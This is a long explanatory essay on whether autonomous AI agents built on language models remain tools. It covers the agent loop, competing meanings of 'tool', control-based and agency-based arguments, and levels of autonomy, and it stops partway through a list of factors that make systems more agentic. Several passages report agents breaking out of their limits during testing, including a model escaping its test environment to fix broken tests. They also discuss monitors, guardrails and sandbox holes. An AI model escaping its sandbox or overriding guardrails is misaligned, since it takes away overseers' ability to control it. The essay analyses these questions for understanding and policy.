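# Whether user-directed autonomous AI agents still count as tools

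## What a user-directed agent is, and four meanings of "tool"

A user-directed agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a user and pursues it by choosing and taking actions over many steps. It is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A chatbot built on such a model answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent built on the same model can work for hours on one instruction, opening files, running programs and changing settings before it reports back.

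People disagree about what kind of thing a user-directed agent is. On the tool view, it remains the user's instrument because it pursues the user's goal. On the control-shift view, long autonomous work moves control from the user to the system because the system decides more and more of what happens. On the delegate view, the agent is like an employee or representative who has limited authority from someone else. The answer affects who should pay for damage and whether a company should release a model that can do such work.

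"Agent" has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own work, "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". OpenAI's definition emphasizes that the task belongs to the user, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model controls how the task is done. This difference accounts for part of the disagreement about whether agents are tools.

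### The agent loop

Suppose the head of a small company types "cut our cloud bill by 20%" into an agent with access to the account the company uses to rent servers and storage. The agent's model only reads and writes text, so it cannot act on the account directly. The scaffold, which engineers also call a "harness", connects the model to everything else. It is ordinary software that feeds the model information, carries out the actions it chooses and calls it again. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the scaffold of OpenAI's software agent Codex works, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes nearly the same cycle for its own agent, Claude Code.

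The scaffold first assembles a text that contains the user's sentence, some standing instructions and a list of functions the model may request. It sends this text to the model, which replies either with a message for the user or with a request for one of the functions. If the reply is a request, the scaffold executes it, appends the output to the text and sends the whole thing back. The cloud-bill job might go like this:

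1. The model requests last month's bill, broken down by service. The scaffold fetches it. Databases make up nearly half.
2. The model requests usage figures for the databases. One large machine has sat almost idle for weeks.
3. The model requests a backup of that machine and then a move to a smaller one. The backup works, but the move fails because a reporting program is still using the machine.
4. The model reads the error, requests the reporting program's timetable, and schedules the move for a quiet hour.
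5. Some dozens of requests later the model writes that projected spending is down 21%, and requests nothing more. The scaffold has nothing left to carry out, so the loop ends and the user reads the message.

A run is everything from the instruction to that last message. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of function calls in a run before control returns to the user. The model itself judges when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context.

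Oliver (2026) also uses resizing a database as an example in *Agentic FinOps*, an article for the FinOps Foundation, an association of people who manage cloud spending. It illustrates the top of a five-level scale, where an agent changes live systems within preset limits. For Oliver, the important distinction is whether a developer wrote the sequence of actions in advance or the model chooses its next action from what it observes.

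### What the user, the developer and the model each fix

The user sets the assigned goal, which is the result asked for, not the steps taken to reach it. The user is whoever issues the initial request, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) notes that this can be another AI agent. The user, or whoever sets the agent up, also sets its limits. In Anthropic's scaffold, they can approve some functions in advance, block others, or require a person's approval for everything. They can also cap the number of steps and the money spent, though both caps are off by default. When the scaffold refuses a request from the model, the model receives a rejection and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

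These settings determine the agent's autonomy, or how much it acts without its user's involvement. Autonomy is separate from capability. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) treats autonomy as a matter of configuration, in that a setting can let a coding agent take many steps from a single prompt, whatever functions it has.

The developer, the company that trained the model, determines how the model tends to behave and usually adds some instructions that the user never typed. In Codex, every item in the prompt has a rank, and a system message whose content OpenAI's server controls ranks highest, above the user's words. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, describes the agent as acting under nested instructions from two or more parties. A third party may well be involved, since Anthropic offers its loop as a kit that other businesses can build into their products. The scaffold's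 author then decides which functions the model can request.

The model decides the rest. In the cloud-bill case, that includes which month the twenty percent is measured against, whether old backups count as waste, and whether a slower website is acceptable. The model will also set itself subgoals, intermediate results on the way to the assigned goal, such as finding every idle server. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel from programming. An agent that adds a feature to an app also decides how long the feature keeps personal data, and a developer may approve the change without anyone having made that choice deliberately. Oliver would not give an agent the cloud-bill assignment, and advises replacing broad mandates to "optimize cloud" with a specific job that has a measurable outcome and limits set in policy, not only in the prompt.

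### Open weights

A model consists of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. If the developer keeps them on its own servers, every pass through the loop sends text to the developer and back. This gives the developer what is called developer control, the ability to monitor the model for misuse, change it, withdraw it or cut off a customer. Open weights are weights that a developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify, and the developer cannot recall them afterwards. They can be used with an existing scaffold because model and scaffold are separate parts. Codex's source code, for example, is public, and according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), its loop is not tied to one company's models. Someone who downloads a capable enough model can therefore run the whole cloud-bill job on private machines, with whatever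 permissions they like and no company involved. Developer control is then gone. User control, which is the user's ability to know what the agent is doing, redirect it and stop it in time, can remain, since a person who owns the machine can still switch it off.

### Four things "tool" can mean

Engineers call the functions on the scaffold's list "tools". An agent uses tools in this sense, but that doesn't settle whether the agent is itself a tool. When people argue about that question, they use "tool" to refer to at least four different properties.

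Sometimes "tool" means something whose goal comes from outside it. In *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a contributor to an online debate about AI proposed that an agent has its own goals while a tool has goals that someone else set, and then wondered what the difference could amount to inside a machine. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) uses the same meaning when it describes AI systems as complex tools that carry out an externally set purpose. For Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, the test is instead whether anyone holds a revocable authorization over the system. Without one, the system is autonomous even if its goals originally came from outside.

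Others use "tool" to mean something the user can steer and stop. This control comes in degrees and depends on circumstances. A driver loses it when the brakes fail, for example. The person who can stop an agent may also not be the person it works for. Ferreira distinguishes ending an agent's authority from shutting it down, and notes that a customer may have one power while the vendor that operates the agent has the other.

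A third use of "tool" is about blame. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, commentators who call generative AI "a tool" say that any harm depends on the user. The paper rejects the label for agents and calls an agent an "actor in society". *AI Narrative Breakdown* argues, by contrast, that talk of independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that are responsible. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the agent a responsibility to shield its user from harm, and gives the user the final responsibility for having used the whole chain of services.

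In the narrowest meaning, a tool shows its results and a person does the acting. This meaning comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell had declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of future machines much more intelligent than people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky objected, among other things, that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI.

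Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it. He described the difference between a tool and an agent using a pair of instructions for each. The first instruction is the same for both, which is to calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given the existing data D. A tool's second instruction is to summarize that calculation for the user, including what A would probably lead to and which alternatives also score well, while an agent's is "Execute Action A." He argued that because most software keeps calculation separate from execution, programmers could build a very intelligent system without the execution step, which would make it far safer. He allowed that a tool might have a fixed set of safe, simple actions for gathering data, and that people could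 widen the set as experience showed it worked.

Critics doubted that such tools would stay tools. *Tools want to become agents* argues that for almost any goal, the best plan a clever enough tool could display is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. A systems administrator commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described giving scripts the power to act with as little human input as possible once they answer a question reliably, because there is always more work to do. Both points are about what happens to tools over time, and neither refutes the definition.

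The agent loop makes Karnofsky's distinction somewhat harder to apply. His two steps remain, since the model chooses an action and the scaffold executes it. But Google Maps finishes its calculation before anyone drives, whereas in the loop each choice can depend on the result of the last action. In the cloud-bill example, the model had no information about the reporting program until the move failed. If the scaffold doesn't execute actions, the model can't do some of the planning either.

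Here is how four objects fare:

| | Goal comes from outside | User can steer and stop it | Bears no responsibility | Leaves action to a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hammer | Yes, it has none of its own | Yes, swing by swing | Yes | Yes, though it has no results to show |
| Calculator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | Yes, the set temperature | Yes, by the dial or the switch | Yes | No, it turns on the heating |
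| Cloud-bill agent | The 20% does, the subgoals do not | Disputed | Disputed | No |

The calculator is a clear example of a tool. The hammer fits Karnofsky's definition only loosely, because he was describing software that produces information. The thermostat acts without anyone approving each action, yet most people would readily call it a tool.

Theorists of agency have long used the thermostat as a test case. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) notes that it counts as an agent under the traditional definition in AI, something that perceives its environment and acts on it. *Agents and Devices* (2018), following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, treats it as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. *Discovering Agents* (2022) excludes the finished device, which would not adapt if the heater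 began to work differently. But it includes the device and its designers together, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would change. By the same reasoning, a trained AI system whose weights no longer change is not, in general, an agent either. So in most of these senses, something like a thermostat can be both an agent and a tool.

The thermostat and the cloud-bill agent differ in where their behavior comes from. A designer fixed the thermostat's rule before anyone installed it. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes between systems that execute a policy someone specified beforehand and systems that use a goal and what they observe to generate a course of action at run time.

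By definition, a user-directed agent takes actions, so it is not a tool in Karnofsky's sense. *ASTELD* (2026) includes action "without per-step human approval" in its definition of an autonomous agent, and the classification it cites reserves "tool mode" for the lowest level of autonomy, where every action needs an instruction. The same model can be set to act or only to propose actions. Claude Code, for example, has a "plan" mode for users who want it to propose changes without executing them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a FinOps Agent that traces a jump in spending to its probable cause and sends the findings to the engineer who owns the resource. It is called an agent and runs in the background on a schedule, but the engineer decides whether to change anything on the servers, so in that respect it is close to a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Overall, though, use has shifted toward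 taking actions. Stein estimated from download figures that functions that directly change something, rather than read or analyze, rose from 27% of agents' function use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

Since the cloud-bill agent does more than advise, someone who calls it a tool must mean that the goal is still the user's, that the user can still stop the agent, or that a person is responsible for the deleted backup. Some of these can be true when others are false. For example, a user might have set the goal but be unable to stop the run in time, and a court might still hold that user liable.

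## The case that an agent with an assigned goal is still a tool

People who hold the tool view usually give one of three reasons. Some say that ordinary engineering can keep an agent under human control. Others say that AI systems lack the mental features that real agency requires. A third group says that an agent's goal always comes from outside it. Each argument uses a different meaning of "tool", so refuting one does not necessarily refute the others.

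### Control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of the control argument. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and call it "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They think keeping control requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs.

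Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, because they think "intelligence" is too vague to reason about. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they want to stop capable systems from gaining much power. Many people who worry about superintelligent machines assume that a capable enough system will gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on alignment, which means getting the system to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think limiting power is feasible because, outside a few areas such as chess, they don't expect AI to be much more capable than people using AI. Where a job needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people run the rest.

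They reject both leaving safety decisions to the model and having a person approve every action. If every action needs approval, either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the product loses out to a less safe one that skips the approvals. They list many techniques between these two extremes, including auditing, monitoring and fail-safes, drawn from older branches of engineering. For the cloud-bill agent, "least privilege", the rule that each actor gets only the access its task needs, could mean an account that can resize databases but can't delete them. A circuit breaker would halt the run if the company's website began to return errors. The backup before the move makes the change reversible, which is another technique on their list. A second, simpler model could also check each proposed action and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

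None of this requires the user to follow the run step by step, so an agent working alone for hours doesn't by itself refute the argument. But the argument depends on who "we" are, because an employer, a cloud provider or a developer controls most of these measures. The head of a small company who types one sentence into an agent may have set up none of them. Organizations could therefore keep control of AI in general while a particular user has very little control over a particular run.

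Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that letting AI do larger tasks from end to end is an "ever-present temptation" and makes the work harder to follow and control. They expected the danger to be self-limiting, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. So their argument depends partly on a prediction about how companies behave.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach the same conclusion in their 2026 writing on agents, but partly for different reasons. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that in February they and a coauthor proposed that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. In June, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) described software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They argue that AI compresses the middle layer, while the outer two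 will resist automation even as models become more capable. If that is right, people keep the parts of the job that make them the users of a tool. The layers are hard to separate in practice, though. The choice of baseline month for the 20% saving looks like a detail of execution to the person who typed the request, but it is also a decision about what to deliver.

In September Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded to incidents in which agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their limits during testing. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they agree with security specialists that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately, and say that known methods would have prevented the best-known case. They still think extra money does more good when spent on control than on alignment. But they say that controlling agents is not a solved problem, and that people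 will be able to control more capable agents only with enough investment in new methods, usable tools and changes to how companies work. They also want the companies to be liable for what their agents do. They now say that, among other mistakes, they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model.

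In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that control needed no breakthroughs and that the market would encourage it. In 2026, keeping an agent under control depended on its developer spending enough to do so, and some developers had not. This weakens the claim that AI is a tool as a plain description. Kapoor and Narayanan still find support for their outlook in the same incidents. The agents were still far from causing serious harm when their behavior became public, they were bad at hiding their traces, and the public reaction was fierce. That is roughly what one would expect if problems with AI appear gradually and people can correct them.

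The main critics are the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Their *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's theses, including the thesis that control without alignment is enough. Its objection about adoption bears most directly on agents. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system must prove reliable on small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. In their example, if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The critics reply that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI is adopted, and often don't wait for any institution's permission. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures are about advice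 more than action, since a doctor who consults a chatbot still treats the patient, but they are evidence that institutions don't reliably decide when a system has earned trust. The admission about basic precautions also partly supports the critics' position.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that present reasoning about its limits no longer applies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as one that self-improvement might cause. The two sides therefore largely agree about what could defeat the control argument, and their deeper disagreement is about whether to expect it.

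Other critics object to the label. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", but accepts that the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend may be right. A contributor to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* thinks "normal" is the wrong word if the view allows for machines like C-3PO from *Star Wars*, which would be about as safe as people. Few viewers would think of C-3PO as an appliance, even though it takes orders.

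### Agency

The second argument applies whether or not anyone is in control. In *AI is not an agent* (2025), Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said on television that AI is an agent and not a tool because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan replies that an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, and that machines currently can't do this. The list closely matches the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of human agency. For Bandura, intentionality is forming plans and committing to them, and forethought is guiding present action by expected results. Self-reactiveness is regulating one's own conduct along the way, and self-reflexivity (Bandura's term was "self-reflectiveness") is examining one's own thoughts and motives.

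Margaryan also argues that calling a machine an agent or a collaborator puts it on the same level as people and takes agency away from them. Citing the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, Margaryan adds that the agency supposedly transferred to machines really goes to whoever designs and controls them.

But a long run contains something that looks like most of the items on the list. The cloud-bill agent made a backup in case the move went wrong, which resembles forethought. When the move failed, it read the error and chose a quieter hour, which resembles self-reactiveness. Margaryan can answer that these are only imitations, but the article gives no test for telling an imitation from the real thing.

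AI researchers generally use an easier standard. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) acknowledges that the conditions for agency are much looser for AI than for people. It uses a functional definition, under which a system has agency if it can generate actions, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt. Ferreira requires action organized around an aim, and counts waiting or asking for clarification as possible signs of agency, since an agent may do either to stay within its permissions. The cloud-bill agent plausibly meets both standards and fails Margaryan's, even if everyone agrees about what happened during the run.

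Even on the strict definition, something can be neither an agent nor a tool. An avalanche, for example, has no forethought, but it isn't anybody's instrument. To show that the system is a tool, Margaryan also needs the claim that a person is directing it. The article's quotation from the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider helps test that claim. In 1960 he imagined a partnership in which people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and perform the evaluations, while computers did the routine work. In the cloud-bill run, the user set the goal and one criterion, the 20%. The model did part of the work Licklider assigned to people, since it formed the hypothesis that an idle database was to blame and judged when the job was finished.

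Archer and Suhendra make a more demanding version of the argument in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (October 2026). They say that what makes intelligence general is the ability to step back when a plan meets obstacles and ask whether it still makes sense. Someone who does this makes the plan their own and becomes responsible for it in a new way. On their account, language models can't do this. They are "plot extenders" that continue whatever story the preceding text has started and never experience the story itself as absurd. Archer and Suhendra don't think that a body, access to tools or the ability to learn from outcomes would by itself change this. They therefore see incidents in which a model seems to have gone rogue as signs of the limits of its generality.

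This explains the cloud-bill run fairly well. The agent treated the failed move as a technical obstacle and never asked whether saving 20% was worth the trouble. It is less clear whether anything an agent did could count against the argument. Even when an agent stops to ask for more context, Archer and Suhendra could say that it is only continuing the plot. If every behavior can be explained that way, the argument is about who can be responsible for a plan and reveals little about who is in control. They also observe that people often carry out other people's plans without thinking. But a clerk who does so is still hard to describe as a tool, and may be harder to redirect than one who thinks.

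Margaryan cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas in support of the tool view. They argue that developers should build AI systems as intelligent tools that help people flourish, not as proxies for human agency. This is a recommendation, and it would make little sense if AI could only ever be a tool. People much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor want the same thing. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* says that "we must ensure that AI remains a human tool", and proposes blocking the path to uncontrollable general AI because AI might otherwise not remain one. *AI as Normal Technology* openly presents its thesis as a description, a prediction and a prescription. Good reasons to keep AI a tool are reasons to build and run agents in certain ways, but they don't show that an agent already at work in someone's cloud account is a tool.

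### The source of goals

The third and simplest argument starts from a premise stated in Western University's *We the Doomers*, that an agent's goal has always come from outside it. In a company, a product manager turns what the business wants into specific goals, which the agent pursues.

An agent seems to remain a tool even when it chooses how to reach its assigned goal. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, uses the example of a driverless taxi. The passenger names a destination, and the car chooses the route and brakes in a split second without consulting anyone. The taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn, and the passenger has still decided where to go. On this view, the cloud-bill agent's 20% goal is like the passenger's destination, and the agent is a tool for reaching it.

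Comparing an assigned goal to an address is a little generous to the agent, because an address is precise. Foster notes that the goals people give agents are often incomplete or in conflict, so the agent has to make tradeoffs. A separate question is how much an agent can choose before it is in effect choosing the goal.

A more direct objection is that employees are also assigned goals. An accountant who spends a month cutting costs because the boss said so is pursuing an assigned goal, and nobody calls the accountant a tool, so an assigned goal can't be enough to make something a tool. Defenders of the tool view can reply that the accountant also has other goals, such as being paid and getting home on time, and can resign. The agent, they can say, has only the goal it was assigned.

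This is a good reply, but training complicates it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text has no goals in the relevant sense, because it doesn't prefer one outcome in the world to another. Developers then add goal-directedness by training the model to follow instructions and rewarding answers that people rate highly. The cloud-bill agent therefore starts every run with some preferences that its user didn't supply. Those preferences came from the developer, but much of what the accountant wants also came from outside, through their upbringing. If an outside origin means the agent's preferences aren't its own, it is hard to see why the same isn't true of the accountant's. The reply needs some other difference between them, such as how stable the preferences are or whether the agent can revise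 them.

Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, distinguish systems by where the structures that guide them are located. They call a system "agentic" if its competence lies in workflows that engineers built around it, and "agentive" if its capabilities arise from within. They think only agentive systems have genuine agency, and they compare systems along five dimensions: goal, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. All five can be applied to the cloud-bill agent.

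The user gives the agent its goal in a sentence, and the agent has nothing left to pursue when the run ends. An agentive system would hold a hierarchy of goals and break large goals into smaller ones itself. The cloud-bill agent already breaks its goal into smaller ones, so it lacks only a top-level goal of its own.

The agent's identity, meaning its understanding of what it is and what role it has, comes from training and from instructions that the developer and the scaffold supply. Xing and colleagues want an identity that evolves as the system gains experience.

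For decision-making, they propose that the system simulate the results of an action before taking it, using a separately trained "world model" that predicts how the world will respond. The cloud-bill agent can reason in words about what might happen, but it learned about the reporting program only by trying the move and failing.

Self-regulation includes deciding when to plan and how much. The agent partly regulates itself, since the model decides when to stop, but only within any limits the user has set.

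On learning, the agent falls clearly on the agentic side. In a fuller kind of agency, learning is "continuous and endogenous", according to the paper as quoted by Downes (2026). Such a system would update its own parameters from its experience in use and would also train on experiences it had simulated. The cloud-bill agent's weights do not change during the run, so it may repeat the mistake next time unless the scaffold saves a note about the reporting program.

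By this account, the cloud-bill agent is mostly agentic, which supports the tool view. The classification in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) gives a similar result. It counts agents built on language models as "agentic" and separates them from "agential" systems, which are fully autonomous and produce themselves.

However, if "agentic" means that competence lies in an engineered workflow, the term describes the cloud-bill agent badly. Its scaffold contains no plan for cutting a bill. The skill the agent used to back up the idle database and choose a quiet hour is in the model, which acquired it through training.

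Developers are also moving more of the work in that direction. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes a system with a "configurator", a component that decides when to plan and how deeply. The paper suggests that the same mechanism could one day govern when an agent updates its world model, revises its identity or reconsiders how it has divided up its long-term goals. Those are several of the dimensions on which today's agents count as agentic. Xing and colleagues themselves propose an architecture for an agentive system, and the comment posted with *Critique of Agent Model* says that better agents come from "models that can harness themselves". Their distinction therefore describes most agents in 2026, but it is a poor basis for a permanent claim about what agents are.

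It may also measure the wrong thing, because whether a planning skill is stored in the scaffold or in the weights doesn't settle whose goal the plan serves. Xing and colleagues say that agentive systems could have greater autonomy and still be under human oversight. If so, such a system would be an agent by all five of their measures but might still be a tool, in the sense that people can steer and stop it.

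### LeCun's guardrails and digital staff

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, claims that engineers can build an AI system's objectives and guardrails into it. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a machine that uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions, computes a cost for each, and chooses the actions with the lowest cost. Part of the cost is hard-wired, so learning can't change it. LeCun has since argued that guardrails should be hard-wired too, alongside the objective for the current task. His machine would check every plan against the guardrails before acting, whereas a language model behaves safely to the extent that its training has made safe answers likely.

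If this design worked, it would combine the control argument with the argument about goals. The machine would be agentive in several respects, since it would do its own planning and even have a configurator, but its goals would come from outside and it couldn't rewrite them. The design gives only limited support to the view that today's agents are tools, because those agents are built on language models and mostly don't work this way.

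Another problem with the design is that a guardrail works only if the world model predicts the result it forbids. Suppose engineers gave the cloud-bill agent a guardrail against interrupting any program in use. An agent with no information about the reporting program would not predict the interruption, so the guardrail would not block the plan. Someone also has to write the guardrails in terms the machine can compute, and "don't make the website annoyingly slow" is harder to write that way than a spending target.

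In 2026 LeCun described the people who will use AI as managers of a digital staff, which is harder to reconcile with the tool view. His description can be read as a remark about the user's job. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying tasks and overseeing AI, and they see no conflict between that and calling AI a tool. But people need to manage staff, as they don't a hammer, because they can't direct everything staff do. A manager judges results, relies on the staff's discretion, and sometimes finds out late what they have done.

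## The case that long autonomous work takes control from the user

On the control-shift view, a user who gives an agent a goal and leaves it to run loses some control over the work, even if the agent does it well. A manager who finds out late what the staff have done loses control in the same way. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) makes the most detailed case for this view. Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues wrote it at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and publishes software for building agents. Their central claim is that the more control a user gives an agent, the greater the risk to people.

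The claim that long autonomous work takes control from the user doesn't require machines to have minds. Mitchell and colleagues say AI agents seem to lack the mental states that philosophers usually require for genuine agency. Margaryan takes a similar position and infers that AI is a tool, but Mitchell and colleagues think a system without genuine agency can still end up making the decisions.

### Five levels of agent

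Mitchell and colleagues sort systems into five levels by how much a language model affects program flow, meaning which of a program's instructions run and in what order. The last column below applies each level to the cloud bill.

| Level | What people control | What the system controls | A cloud-bill version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple processor | Everything | Nothing in the flow | The program sends the model last month's bill and prints the summary that comes back |
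| Router | How each function works | When each function runs | The model reads the bill and picks one of two branches, "alert the finance team" or "file it" |
| Tool call | What functions the program carries out | How it carries them out | Once a month the program asks the model for one change, and the model fills in which machine to shrink and by how much |
| Multi-step agent | What functions exist | Which to use, when and how | The model requests figures, backups and moves in a loop until it judges the job finished |
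| Fully autonomous agent | Nothing | Everything | The model writes its own program for finding and removing waste, and runs it |

The middle row is a little unclear. In its sample code, the model picks both the function and its settings, so people control "what" only in the sense that someone wrote the list of functions. *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), an earlier Hugging Face post by the same four authors, says more exactly that at this level the developer controls all the possible functions and when they run, while the system controls how.

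In a tool call, the program calls the model at a point a programmer chose and then continues. The biggest change comes at the next level, the multi-step agent, where the model's output determines whether there is another step. Nobody writes the sequence of steps in advance, so nobody can read it before the agent runs. The agent loop in Codex and Claude Code is at least at this level.

Mitchell and colleagues studied how risk changes with an agent's level of autonomy by collecting statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and the news. They grouped what people hoped for from agents under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and asked how more autonomy would affect each one. They found that benefits and risks both grow for some values, including efficiency and relevance, and that risks grow for privacy, safety and security. One reason is that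 errors build on each other. At the lowest level of autonomy, a model that misreads a bill produces a bad summary, while a multi-step agent may take twenty further steps based on the same mistake. Another reason is that actions that are safe individually can be harmful in combination. An agent that works through a computer's ordinary windows and menus can also delete files or spend money from a stored card without triggering an alert, because it has the same access as the computer's owner.

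Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on kinds of risk and did not count accidents at each level of autonomy. The level alone doesn't determine how dangerous a system is. A router that decides whether to pass on a hospital alarm could do more harm than a multi-step agent that sorts holiday photographs all day. Their conclusion is plausible when systems do the same job with the same access, because a system that makes more decisions has more chances to make a bad one.

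"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" recommends that developers stop short of full autonomy and build semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control. The balance of risks and benefits then depends on how autonomous the system is, how difficult the task is and what the people involved do. The paper also calls for reliable ways to override an agent, clear boundaries on where it operates, and new methods for checking that it stays inside them. Its historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and found the error. Those computers were not agents, but the example supports having a person check before anything irreversible happens.

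Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a tool, recommend many of the same safeguards as Mitchell and colleagues. The two groups disagree more about whether people can stay in control as systems do more. Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary engineering can achieve this, whereas Mitchell and colleagues think each increase in autonomy takes away some control.

### Whose control the levels describe

The paper's table uses "human" where the earlier post uses "the developer". The post is more accurate, which is a problem for the argument because the developer and the user are usually different people.

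The head of a small company who uses accounting software has never controlled its program flow, because programmers set it long before the software was sold. If a model takes over the flow, the programmers lose that control. The user may even gain some, since someone who could never have written a script to shrink a database can now have it done by typing a sentence. So a table about who controls program flow can't show by itself that "the more control a user cedes" describes what happens as the levels rise.

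A user can also have more control over a system whose model directs the program flow than over one whose flow is fixed. A script that deletes every server that has been idle for thirty days contains no model and has a fixed flow, but it can wreck a business while the owner is asleep. An agent might instead write and run its own code in a sealed copy of the company's cloud account, and need the owner's approval before any change reaches the real one. The script is below the bottom of the scale and the agent is at the top, yet the owner has more control over the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* allows for such cases by treating autonomy as a deliberate design decision.

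Users do lose something as systems move up the levels, though. User control includes knowing what the agent is doing, and one way to know what a program will do is to read it first, or to pay someone who can. That works for the deletion script but not for the cloud-bill agent, which has no complete script until the run is over. At higher levels, inspection in advance is less useful, so users have to rely more on watching the run and stopping it. Whether they can do that over many hours depends on the people and scaffolds involved, which the levels don't cover.

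The top level is also a problem, because the table defines a fully autonomous agent as one whose model creates and executes new code, and ordinary commercial coding agents do this routinely. Mitchell and colleagues adapted their levels from a table that Hugging Face engineers had written for developers. In Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation*, the top level includes "code agents", which act by writing code and can define their own functions. The free smolagents library helps people build these agents. If the table defines full autonomy, Mitchell and colleagues are asking developers not to build a kind of agent that their own employer, Hugging Face, helps people build.

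The paper's text defines fully autonomous agents more narrowly, as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". That would exclude most coding agents, which work inside limits that somebody has set. Hugging Face's documentation, for example, describes an interpreter that runs the model's Python code in a secure environment. An agent that can access only twelve monthly bills and writes a ten-line script to add them up would be fully autonomous by the table's definition, but clearly not by the text's.

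The narrower definition is better because the potential damage depends on what the code can reach. A multi-step agent with a ready-made "delete database" function can do much more damage than the agent with the ten-line script, although it is a level lower. But the narrower definition also changes what the paper is about. Few companies would advertise an agent with no constraints at all, so the recommendation no longer rules out much that is on sale and applies mainly to agents whose constraints fail.

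*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book about the dangers of AI, recalls that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. It remarks that when a screwdriver can plan its way out of the toolbox, it may be time to stop calling it just a tool. The episode shows that people can be wrong about whether a boundary they set will hold. It doesn't show that the model had goals of its own, since it was still pursuing an assigned one. Mitchell and colleagues similarly worry that an agent might come up with a process that overrides a guardrail. On the narrower definition, then, nobody can tell an agent's level of autonomy from its design, because a semi-autonomous agent can become fully autonomous when it finds a hole in its sandbox.

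### What makes a system more agentic

Mitchell and colleagues were building on older work. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wrote when language-model agents were mostly experiments. They didn't use levels. They named four characteristics, each a matter of degree, that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is how far the system can reach a goal that people give it without being told how.
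- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
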